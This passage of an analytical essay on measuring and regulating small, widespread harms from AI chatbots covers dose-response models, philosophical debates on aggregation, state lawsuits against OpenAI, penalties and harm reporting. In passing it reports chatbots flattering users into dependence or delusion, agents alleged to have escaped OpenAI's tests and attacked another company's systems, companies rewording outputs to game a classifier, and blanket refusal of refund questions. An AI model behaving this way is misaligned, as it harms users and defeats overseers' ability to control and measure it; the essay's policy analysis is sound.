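The main problem with the 500 cases is that nobody has measured the risk from so small a dose. Even at much higher doses, it is hard to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer, as Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* A billion people will develop roughly 200 million cancers anyway, so no study could detect 500 extra cases.

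Regulators still have to decide how to treat small doses of radiation. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that in July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed keeping the linear model because there was no agreed replacement. But Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) report in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* that nuclear operators would no longer have to analyse doses to the public below 25 millirem (0.00025 sieverts) a year.

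A cut-off for each person's dose ignores how many people are exposed. If a million people received just under the cut-off, the linear model would predict about 12 cases for each year of exposure. The NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem (1,000 millirem to one person) as an example of a reasonable price for avoiding radiation. At that price, preventing this exposure would be worth about $130 million a year, though few sites could expose so many people to that much radiation.

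The nuclear industry wants looser rules for very low radiation doses. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the industry complains of a "double standard", since nobody controls the doses people get from food or flights. But a passenger gets a flight in return for the dose, while someone who lives near a nuclear plant may get very little in return.

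Estimates of harm from chatbots can depend just as heavily on the choice of dose-response model. Suppose a trial finds that talking to an AI companion for two hours a day lowers life satisfaction by 0.2 points, and 100 million people use one for five minutes a day. A linear model puts the loss at about 0.008 points each, or 830,000 WELLBYs a year in total. If the harm starts only at 30 minutes a day, the total is zero. The trial can't show which model is right because it tested only two hours a day. A trial of five minutes a day would be more useful, but the effect would be far too small to detect.

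If there is a threshold, average use is also misleading. A hundred people who each use the companion for ten minutes a day have the same average as a group in which five people use it for 200 minutes and the other 95 don't use it. With a threshold of 30 minutes, nobody in the first group is harmed, but all five users in the second group are.

### When small risks cause most of the harm

Ignoring small harms can be a worse mistake than adding them up. The refund errors cost an average of 0.08 cents per conversation, so a regulator who ignored anything under a cent would miss losses of $41.6 million a year.

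The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose similarly argued that reducing a small risk for many people often does more for public health than reducing a large risk for a few, as John explains in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*. Suppose a million people each have a 0.1% risk of an illness, and another 10,000 each have a 5% risk. The first group will have 1,000 cases and the second 500. A programme that treats only people with a risk above 1% would miss two-thirds of the cases.

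Rose used Down's syndrome as a real example. In his figures, the risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But the younger mothers had 78% of all births, so they had about half of the babies with Down's syndrome, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13%.

This is compatible with the ICRP's warning, because doctors had counted these babies. The risk to each young mother was small, but nobody had to infer it from the risk to older mothers. A small risk belongs in an estimate if someone has measured it at roughly the level that people face.

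Rose also described the "prevention paradox", in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. Even a small side effect can then outweigh the benefit. In one large trial, a cholesterol drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year.

A warning on every chatbot conversation could have the same problem. If it took two seconds to read, users would spend about 556,000 hours a week reading it across a billion conversations. Even if the warning prevented all the refund losses, it would do more harm than good if people valued their time at more than $1.44 an hour. Showing it only in the 10 million conversations about refunds would cut the time to about 5,600 hours, and the warning could then easily be worthwhile.

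But low-risk people don't always suffer most of the harm. In the earlier example with vulnerable users, 5% of users suffered 78% of the losses.

### Whether unnoticeable harms count

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, with 100 baked beans on each plate. A hundred bandits arrive, and each one eats a villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate, and the villagers go hungry again. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover as saying that the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", since nobody can notice the loss of one bean.

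Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) calls this his Principle of Divisibility. In either week, each bandit eats 100 of the 10,000 beans, so he does a hundredth of the damage.

Derek Parfit developed this idea in his 1984 chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". He imagined a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but together the torturers cause agony.

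Parfit concluded that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. Otherwise, the pain after one press would be no worse than before, the pain after two would be no worse than after one, and so on up to a thousand. Agony would then be no worse than the mild pain the victims started with, which is absurd. The alternative is to accept that a series of steps can make things worse overall even though no single step does. Even then, he argued, the torturers act wrongly because of what they do together.

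Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore such small effects but finds Parfit's three main arguments for this view "highly questionable". Parfit later withdrew his earlier claim that we sometimes need to judge an act by what a whole group does, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988).

Most of this debate is about many people who each do very little, but an AI company is more like one bandit who takes a bean from each of a million plates. The $4 refund losses are real money, whether or not users notice them. So both Glover's and Parfit's arguments support counting them.

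Responsibility is harder to assign when an effect falls on the whole public and only the group seems to do harm, as with the 10,000 near-identical letters to a council. Another of Glover's examples suggests an answer. If too many people turn on electric heaters when power is short, the supply fails. Most heaters make no difference, but one of them causes the failure. Similarly, if the council stops reading after a certain number of letters, and nobody knows that number, each letter has a small chance of being the one that reaches it.

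### Whether small harms can outweigh a grave one

Even if small harms count, it may be that no number of them is as bad as a death. US officials value a statistical life at $14.2 million, which equals about 3.6 million losses of $4, or the losses from 18 weeks of wrong refund advice. If a company had time to prevent either those losses or one death, the two would score about equally on the harm equation.

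Many people would prevent the death without hesitation. T. M. Scanlon defended that choice in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a technician at a television station is trapped under equipment that is giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argued that we should free him at once, however many people are watching, because each viewer's complaint is much weaker than his. On this view, we compare people's complaints one at a time and don't add up the small ones.

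John Taurek went further in 1977 and denied that we must save five strangers rather than one. Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that Taurek's view would also mean we need not relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. Few philosophers have accepted Taurek's view, and the harm equation would be useless if he were right.

Alastair Norcross defended adding up all harms in *Comparing Harms* (1997), arguing that enough mild headaches can be worse than a death. He reasoned that for any harm, a much larger number of slightly milder harms would be worse. Repeating this step leads from one death to a vast number of mild headaches that would be worse. He also pointed out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people think it acceptable to allow faster driving for convenience.

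Scanlon's defenders can reply that drivers share both the risk and the convenience, so each may accept the arrangement, whereas the technician gets nothing in return for his pain.

Another argument for adding small harms concerns repeated choices. Philosophy, et cetera's *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes Parfit's example of a rule that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. Suppose a million people follow this rule a million times, and each of them gets the year once. Everyone gains one year, which is less than the almost one million minutes, or about 1.9 years, that everyone would have gained if they had chosen the minutes every time.

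This argument is strong when the same people face the choice many times, as users of an assistant do. It is weaker when the grave harm always falls on the same few people, because they never get their share of the small benefits.

Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) takes a middle position, adding up smaller harms only if each is serious enough to be relevant to the gravest harm at stake. A smaller harm passes this test if you could justifiably protect yourself from it instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. You could not justifiably let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches outweighs a death. But you could perhaps refuse to lose the use of your legs to save a stranger's life, so enough cases of paralysis might outweigh a death.

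Voorhoeve and Scanlon both hold that no number of $4 losses could outweigh a death. The same would presumably go for two-second delays, so a company could not refuse to add a warning that saved lives because the delays would add up to half a million hours of users' time. For Norcross, the answer would depend on how many lives the warning saved.

But these philosophers would disagree much less if the company were only deciding whether to spend $5 million a year to prevent $41.6 million in refund losses. Nobody's life is at stake in that decision, so adding up the money is reasonable.

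A tiny chance of death differs from a tiny loss because the burden on anyone who dies is not trivial. In the earlier example, wrong answers about medicines kill one person a week on average. Before a death happens, each user has only a slight complaint, because their own risk is small. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether to judge such risks before or after the event.

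The second view seems better for a risk that a company takes every week. The company should expect about 52 deaths a year, and the chance that nobody dies is practically zero. Parfit made a similar point about nuclear engineers. Suppose 100 reactors each have 1,000 parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. Engineers who ignored such small chances could expect a catastrophe every ten days.

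Scanlon's approach has the most trouble with effects on the public as a whole. If opinions in a town become slightly more alike, it is hard to find anyone with a complaint. Someone who believes this is harmful would have to show that it makes particular people worse off, for example by leading the council to make bad decisions.

### Subtracting the benefits

An assistant that gets some refund advice wrong may get much more of it right. Suppose its good advice saves users $6 million a week compared with searching the web. Its wrong advice costs them $800,000 a week compared with correct advice, but only $200,000 compared with a web search. The net benefit over a web search is therefore $5.8 million a week. Subtracting $800,000 instead would understate the benefit, because that figure is measured against correct advice and the $6 million is measured against a web search.

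The net figure is the right one for deciding whether people should have the assistant at all. Banning it would prevent the errors but leave users $5.8 million a week worse off.

If better checks would remove the wrong advice and leave the good advice alone, the company should compare their cost with the $800,000 in harm rather than use the net figure. Users keep the $6 million in benefits either way. But if the only remedy is to make the assistant refuse a third of all refund questions, users could lose about $2 million a week in good advice, so the company should count that loss too.

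A net figure can also hide who loses. Suppose good advice saves a typical user $50 a year and bad advice costs her $4. She is $46 better off and would probably accept that trade if she knew about it. But if vulnerable users suffer most of the losses and get few of the savings, they can end up worse off even when the total shows a large net gain.

Economists sometimes defend a policy with a net gain by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But the losers remain worse off if nobody compensates them. Similarly, a company normally cannot defeat a negligence claim by showing that it gave other customers good advice.

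The ICRP's rules deal with this with more than one test. Any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm overall. A plant that passes this test must still not push any person's dose above a fixed limit. The limits don't apply to patients, who normally benefit from their own exposure. An evaluator could likewise report the assistant's net benefit alongside the number of users it leaves more than, say, $500 worse off.

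The ICRP also says that people should keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the limits. The comparable question for the company is whether it can correct errors at a reasonable cost. The NRC has proposed dropping the phrase. Zhang reports that it did so because it thinks people have treated the phrase as "as low as possible", at great expense and with little gain in safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, says there is no technical reason for the change.

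### Harms that addition misses

The harm equation can also give too low a total. Suppose flattering replies do nothing to a user until she has had 20 in a month, and 1% of users who reach that number then develop delusions. A trial of a single reply would find a q of zero, so the equation would give a total of zero even for a billion conversations. But if 100,000 users reached 20 replies in a month, 1,000 of them would develop delusions.

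Even with money, repeated small losses can do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. Losing $4 once is hardly noticeable, but losing it 100 times may leave someone unable to pay a bill and owing a late fee as well. A long trial with several levels of exposure, like Pandora's trial of adverts, could detect such effects.

Adding up individual effects can even make a harm look like a benefit. Suppose a million people apply for jobs and employers offer 100,000 interviews, so each applicant has a 10% chance. In a small trial, an assistant writes some of the application letters and raises those applicants' chances to 15%. Multiplying this five-point gain by a million applicants gives 50,000 extra interviews. But if everyone uses the assistant, there are still only 100,000 interviews. Employers may also find it harder to choose, because all the letters sound alike.

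Parfit described the same problem among fishermen on a lake. Each can catch more by fishing harder, but if they all do so, the stock collapses and everyone catches less.

Comparing individuals becomes even less useful once nearly everyone uses an assistant. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that the disease was genetic, because only inherited differences would be left to explain who fell ill. Likewise, if every resident of a town uses the same assistant, researchers can't learn how it has affected local opinion by comparing residents, so they have to compare whole towns.

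More similar opinions can do harm even if nobody's own judgment gets worse. Suppose a council asks 10,000 residents to guess the cost of a new bridge and takes the average. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out. If the errors are correlated, the average is only as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of residents and r is the correlation between any two residents' errors. With a correlation of just 0.01, the 10,000 residents are worth about 99 independent people. People read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their errors would be correlated even without an assistant. But if a shared assistant raises the correlation from 0.01 to 0.02, the effective number falls to about 50. To make up for that, the assistant would have to halve the variance of the errors in residents' individual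 guesses.

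## What regulators can do with an estimate

A shopper who has lost $4 is unlikely to sue, and nobody can bring a legal claim over opinions in a town becoming more alike. A government agency can act without a victim coming forward. An estimate of the total harm helps it decide whether to act and how large a penalty to ask for.

### Why scattered harm favours regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making companies careful: liability, which makes a company pay after it has harmed someone, and regulation, which sets out in advance the precautions it must take.

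Shavell gave two reasons to prefer regulation to lawsuits. A company may never be sued, because its victims are scattered, the harm takes years to appear or nobody can tell who caused it. Or it may have too little money to pay for the harm, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it enough. The refund errors fit the first reason closely. The second hardly applies to a company that can easily afford $41.6 million a year, but it would matter for a start-up whose chatbot might contribute to deaths.

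He also gave two reasons to prefer liability. The first is that companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks and what it would cost to reduce them. Suppose a regulator ordered every AI company to spend $5 million a year on checking refund advice. That would make sense for the assistant in the running example, but the same checks would prevent only $416,000 of losses at a rival with a hundredth of the users. Under liability, the rival could decide for itself whether the checks were worth the money. The second reason is that liability is cheaper to run, because courts act only when someone sues, while inspectors have to visit careful companies too.

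Shavell concluded that a mixture of regulation and lawsuits is often best. He thought that following the rules should not automatically protect a company from lawsuits, because the company would then have no reason to deal with dangers the regulator had missed.

An agency can also sue after the harm has happened, on behalf of everyone affected, even if the assistant's terms of use waive class actions. Most US enforcement against chatbots so far has taken this form.

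### The unfairness test

The FTC can act against "unfair" business practices. Under a test Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Congress took the test from a 1980 FTC policy statement. Under that statement, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". The pest control company Orkin, for example, had promised customers a fixed annual fee and then raised it for about 207,000 of them. The increase brought in more than $7 million, or roughly $34 per customer. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this was unfair.

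The agency doesn't have to show which consumers lost money, so it isn't blocked by the standing rules that defeated most of the class in *TransUnion*. But it does have to show that the practice causes the injury, which requires evidence on q, the counterfactual effect, as well as a count of wrong answers.

The $41.6 million a year in refund losses would probably count as substantial. The 1980 statement rules out trivial and speculative harms and says emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, but it does count risks to health. An agency could therefore use the test against an assistant that discourages people from taking their medication, but it would struggle to use it against one that makes them slightly lonelier or shifts their politics.

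The company would argue that users could avoid the loss because it warns them that the assistant makes mistakes. A trial could test this by showing the warning to only half the people who get wrong advice. If q is 0.2 without the warning and 0.18 with it, the warning hardly helps.

The benefits that count against the harm depend on which practice the agency challenges. If it challenges the assistant as a whole, the company can point to the $6 million a week that good advice saves users. If it challenges the decision to release the assistant without better checks, the only benefit is the $5 million a year that the company saved. The agency doesn't need a precise estimate to show that the harm exceeds those savings, because even the bottom of the first range, $0.12 million a week, comes to about $6.2 million a year. With Shlyakhter's wider safety margin, however, the bottom falls to $2.4 million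 a year, and the company could argue that the checks might not be worth their cost.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting money back for consumers. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and many can seek fines for a first violation.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, nine of which also name Sam Altman personally. Four counts rely on the state's consumer protection law. The others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance (harm to the community as a whole). The state alleges that the injuries are substantial, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided them and that no benefits outweigh them. This is essentially the FTC's test.

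Florida relies on individual cases and published studies as evidence and does not estimate the total harm. The cases include suicides, killings and a man whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had broken modern cryptography. These cases can't show how often such things happen or how many would have happened anyway.

Some of the studies support the complaint less than they appear to. The complaint cites the trial by Fang and colleagues for the finding that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, but those people chose how much to use it, so the finding doesn't show that using it made them lonelier. The complaint also cites the medical trial by Bean and colleagues as showing that people misdiagnose themselves just as often with a chatbot as without one. This result helps Florida argue that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT made anyone's health worse, because an equal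 error rate implies a q of about zero.

Florida may not need q for its deception claims. Under the state's law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The state can try to prove that from OpenAI's advertisements and what the company knew, much as the plaintiffs in *Kahn* rely on Anthropic's sales page. The total harm becomes more important when a court decides how much OpenAI should pay.

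On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits against OpenAI, each in its own state court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states have the same lawyers and that long passages of the suits are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of making ChatGPT flattering so that people would depend on it.

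The suits rely mainly on state consumer protection laws, though Montana adds a privacy claim and Iowa has a separate count about tests of autonomous AI agents. Bernard and Hendrix describe the complaints as mostly giving examples of physical harm, along with warnings from whistleblowers. The complaints also mention poor tax advice, the closest example to the refund case. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want fines, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

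OpenAI replied that it has protections for young users that many rivals lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It said that "while no system can be perfect", it would keep adding safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also wants rules that apply to the whole industry, which is reasonable but doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own product.

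More states have followed. Oregon sued on 17 November, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a similar case in Texas. California also sued on 17 November, but over agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests and attacked another company's systems, not over conversations.

The courts have mostly dealt with preliminary questions. In September a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). AI companies have tried to use Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, whose replies come from the company's own product.

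The states modeled their approach on their case against Meta over the safety of young people on social media, which ended in a settlement in August 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion, while Newsroom America says the states' approach won $942 million from Meta. The smaller figure may cover only part of what Meta has to pay.

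The states had better evidence of how widespread the harm was in their case against Meta, because they could use the company's own survey of Instagram users. No comparable survey of ChatGPT users has become public, and OpenAI's figures on users in distress don't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Forty-two attorneys general also backed the case against Meta in 2023, compared with eight in October's action.

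### How large a penalty should be

If a company expects to get away with the harm three times out of four, a penalty equal to the harm is too small to deter it. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell set out the standard correction in *Punitive Damages* (1998):

penalty = harm / chance of having to pay

If a year of refund losses comes to $41.6 million and the company has a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty is $166.4 million ($41.6 million / 0.25). The company's expected penalty is then $41.6 million, the same as the harm. If the company also has to compensate users, the agency should subtract the compensation from the penalty.

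When the harm is uncertain, the agency should start from the average estimate. That average was about $1.3 million a week, or $67 million a year, using the wide range given earlier. The chance that the company will have to pay is usually harder to estimate. If the agency assumes a 1% chance and the true chance is 10%, it will ask for ten times too much, and the company may withdraw useful features to avoid the risk.

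Consumer laws generally set a maximum fine for each violation. Florida's is $10,000. In a case about drivers' data, Iowa asked for up to $40,000 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The total fine depends on what counts as a violation, which may be a company decision, an advertisement, a user or a single reply.

The assistant in the running example gives 52 million wrong answers about refunds a year. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation. If a similar law imposed a $1,000 fine for every wrong answer about refunds, the company would owe $52 billion for $41.6 million of harm, or 1,250 times the harm. A fine of 80 cents per answer would match the harm. If a court instead treated the release of the faulty model as one violation, it could impose only a $1,000 fine, which the company would ignore.

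The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the state's claim at $2.035 billion. Oregon's consumer law allows fines of up to $25,000 for a wilful violation, so at the maximum rate the claim would equal 81,400 violations. A court can't tell from that number how much harm Oregonians suffered.

Judges can usually set a lower amount, and an estimate of the harm gives them a starting point. In 2017 a judge ordered the television company Dish Network to pay $280 million for about 65 million illegal telemarketing calls, roughly $4 a call. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Chicago sent the penalty back and told the judge to start with the harm the calls had done, not Dish's wealth, and then multiply that figure to account for violations that go unpunished. This approach is close to Polinsky and Shavell's rule.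 Dish later settled for $210 million.

When many states sue at once, each should count only its own residents' losses. If ten states each claimed the full $41.6 million, the company would pay ten times the harm, even before any court multiplied the damages.

Better monitoring would allow smaller penalties. If a regulator could measure the refund errors every year, the chance of having to pay would approach 100%, and a fine of $41.6 million would be enough.

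### What companies have to report now

US investigators mostly get data by demanding it. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, as Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena covers records on health data, flattery, the treatment of minors and how ChatGPT keeps people using it. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions.

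A demand for information can take years to produce anything useful. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Those subpoenas concerned the escaped agents, but a company could resist questions about private conversations in the same way. An investigator also has to know what to ask for, and the company may never have measured it.

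The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their "systemic risks" every year, including risks to public health and minors. They also have to reduce those risks, pay for an outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

Lawmakers wrote these duties for services that host or search other people's content, so they don't fit chatbots well. ChatGPT's web search is the clearest candidate for coverage. OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly EU users in 2025, far above the threshold, but the duties begin only after the European Commission designates a service. In late 2025 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. If it designated only the search feature, conversations that don't use the web might remain outside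 the rules.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health or society that spreads at scale, which could in principle cover small harms to many people. But the accompanying code of practice concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so developers' risk assessments are unlikely to cover small harms such as wrong refund advice.

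The two laws also leave a gap in who can sue. The EU asks companies to think about harm to groups, and the AI Act often mentions groups at risk, but the Act gives those groups no right of their own to go to court. Consumer organisations can sue over breaches of either law, but only on behalf of consumers, so a self-employed builder who got bad advice about his business is left out. Data-protection law covers people whose personal data a company has used, which may not include someone harmed by a general pattern in the model. A court can order a company to stop for everyone's benefit, but compensation normally goes only to people the court can identify.

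California's companion chatbot law has a narrower reporting duty. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The number will be hard to interpret without knowing how many users were suicidal. An operator that refers 10,000 of 12,000 suicidal users will report the same figure as one that refers 10,000 of 50,000. New York's law requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts but doesn't require an annual count.

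In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed that AI companies publish transparency reports like those of social media companies. For each kind of harmful output, a company would give a definition, explain how it looks for such output, report how often users encountered it and assess how well its safeguards work. The reports would cover bad medical, legal and financial advice as well as forbidden uses such as making child abuse images. A small sample of conversations would be enough, because the company only needs to estimate a rate.

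Such reports would give the public its first regular figures for p, the harmful-output rate. They would be more useful if companies also gave the error rates of their classifiers, since false flags alone can make a rate ten times too high. But if each company chose its own definitions, readers could not compare the figures, and a company with a strict definition of harm would look worse than a careless company.

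### Asking every company the same question

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) solved a similar problem with a network called Sentinel, which covers the health records of more than 100 million people. Insurers and hospitals keep the records on their own computers in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends them all the same program. Each organization runs the program and sends back totals, so patients' records never leave its computers.

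In 2011, for example, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding in people taking a new blood thinner, dabigatran. A pilot version of Sentinel compared them with people taking an older drug, warfarin, and found no higher rate of bleeding. Doctors had probably reported more cases because the drug was new. But this comparison barely adjusted for differences between the patients. A larger FDA study in 2014 that did adjust for them found more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran, though fewer strokes and deaths. The quick comparison had corrected the misleading impression from the reports but missed the higher risk of gut bleeding.

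A network for chatbots could work like this:

1. The regulator defines a harm, such as telling someone that a shop must accept a return when it need not.
2. It sends every large AI company the same classifier and the same instructions for drawing a random sample.
3. Each company runs the classifier on its own logs, and trained reviewers check some of the flagged and unflagged conversations.
4. The company returns the totals, with a little random noise to protect users.
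5. The regulator corrects the rates for classifier errors and compares the companies.

The insurance records Sentinel uses show who later went to hospital, but a chat log normally ends before the shopper goes back to the shop. This network's queries would therefore measure p but usually not q or s.

A regulator could get some evidence on q by asking companies about experiments they have already run, such as OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering update. Nobody outside the company would have to read users' conversations.

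Unlike an insurer, which has little reason to hide a drug's side effects, an AI company would be reporting on itself, so the regulator would need to check its answers. The regulator could talk to each assistant through ordinary accounts, keep the faulty replies and see whether the company's classifier had flagged them. It could also send inspectors to repeat a query on the company's premises, and it could impose heavy fines for false answers.

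### Privacy, cost and free speech

Even a system that returns only totals could threaten privacy. Reviewers would still have to read some conversations. A government that can ask about refund advice could also ask how many people in one district had discussed a protest or an abortion. Noise and minimum group sizes protect individuals, but they don't stop a government from learning about a group. The law should therefore list the harms a regulator may ask about, and the regulator should publish every query. With those limits, the network would be less intrusive than a subpoena for the conversations themselves.

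Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. The earlier plan for checking one kind of harm took about 530 hours of reading, so checking 20 kinds would take 10,600 hours, or $636,000 at $60 an hour. Hiring doctors and lawyers as readers would cost more, and so would covering many languages, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. For a company with a billion users, the cost is still small compared with $41.6 million of harm from refund errors alone. It could ruin a start-up, so the duty should apply only above a certain number of users.

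In the US, companies could argue that compulsory reports violate their freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies explain how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the state was forcing companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A requirement to report figures on wrong refund advice should be easier to defend because the figures are factual, and requiring a confidential report to a regulator should be easier to defend than requiring a public one. Compulsory reports on political bias would be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge.

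### When companies improve the number instead of the product

Once a reported rate affects a company's fines or reputation, the company has a reason to lower the rate, whether or not doing so reduces harm. Suppose the regulator's classifier looks for statements that a shop "must" accept a return, and the company trains its assistant to write "should normally" instead. The reported rate might fall by half while shoppers lose as much as before. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests but not in normal driving.

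The company could also cut the error rate to zero by making the assistant refuse all questions about refunds, but users would then lose the good advice too. A regulator should therefore ask for the refusal rate alongside the error rate.

Keeping part of the measurement secret would help. The regulator could publish its definition of the harm but change the classifier each year, and have people check a fresh sample that no classifier has processed. Every few years, it could pay for a new trial to see whether the replies that now pass still cost people money.

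Companies' incentive not to measure harm is harder to remove. The states used Meta's own survey against it, so a company may now decide not to run one. If only companies that measure harm can be punished for it, careless companies gain an advantage over careful ones. Making every large company answer the same queries removes most of that advantage. The regulator could also offer lower penalties to a company that finds a harm the regulator has not yet thought of, reports it promptly and fixes it.
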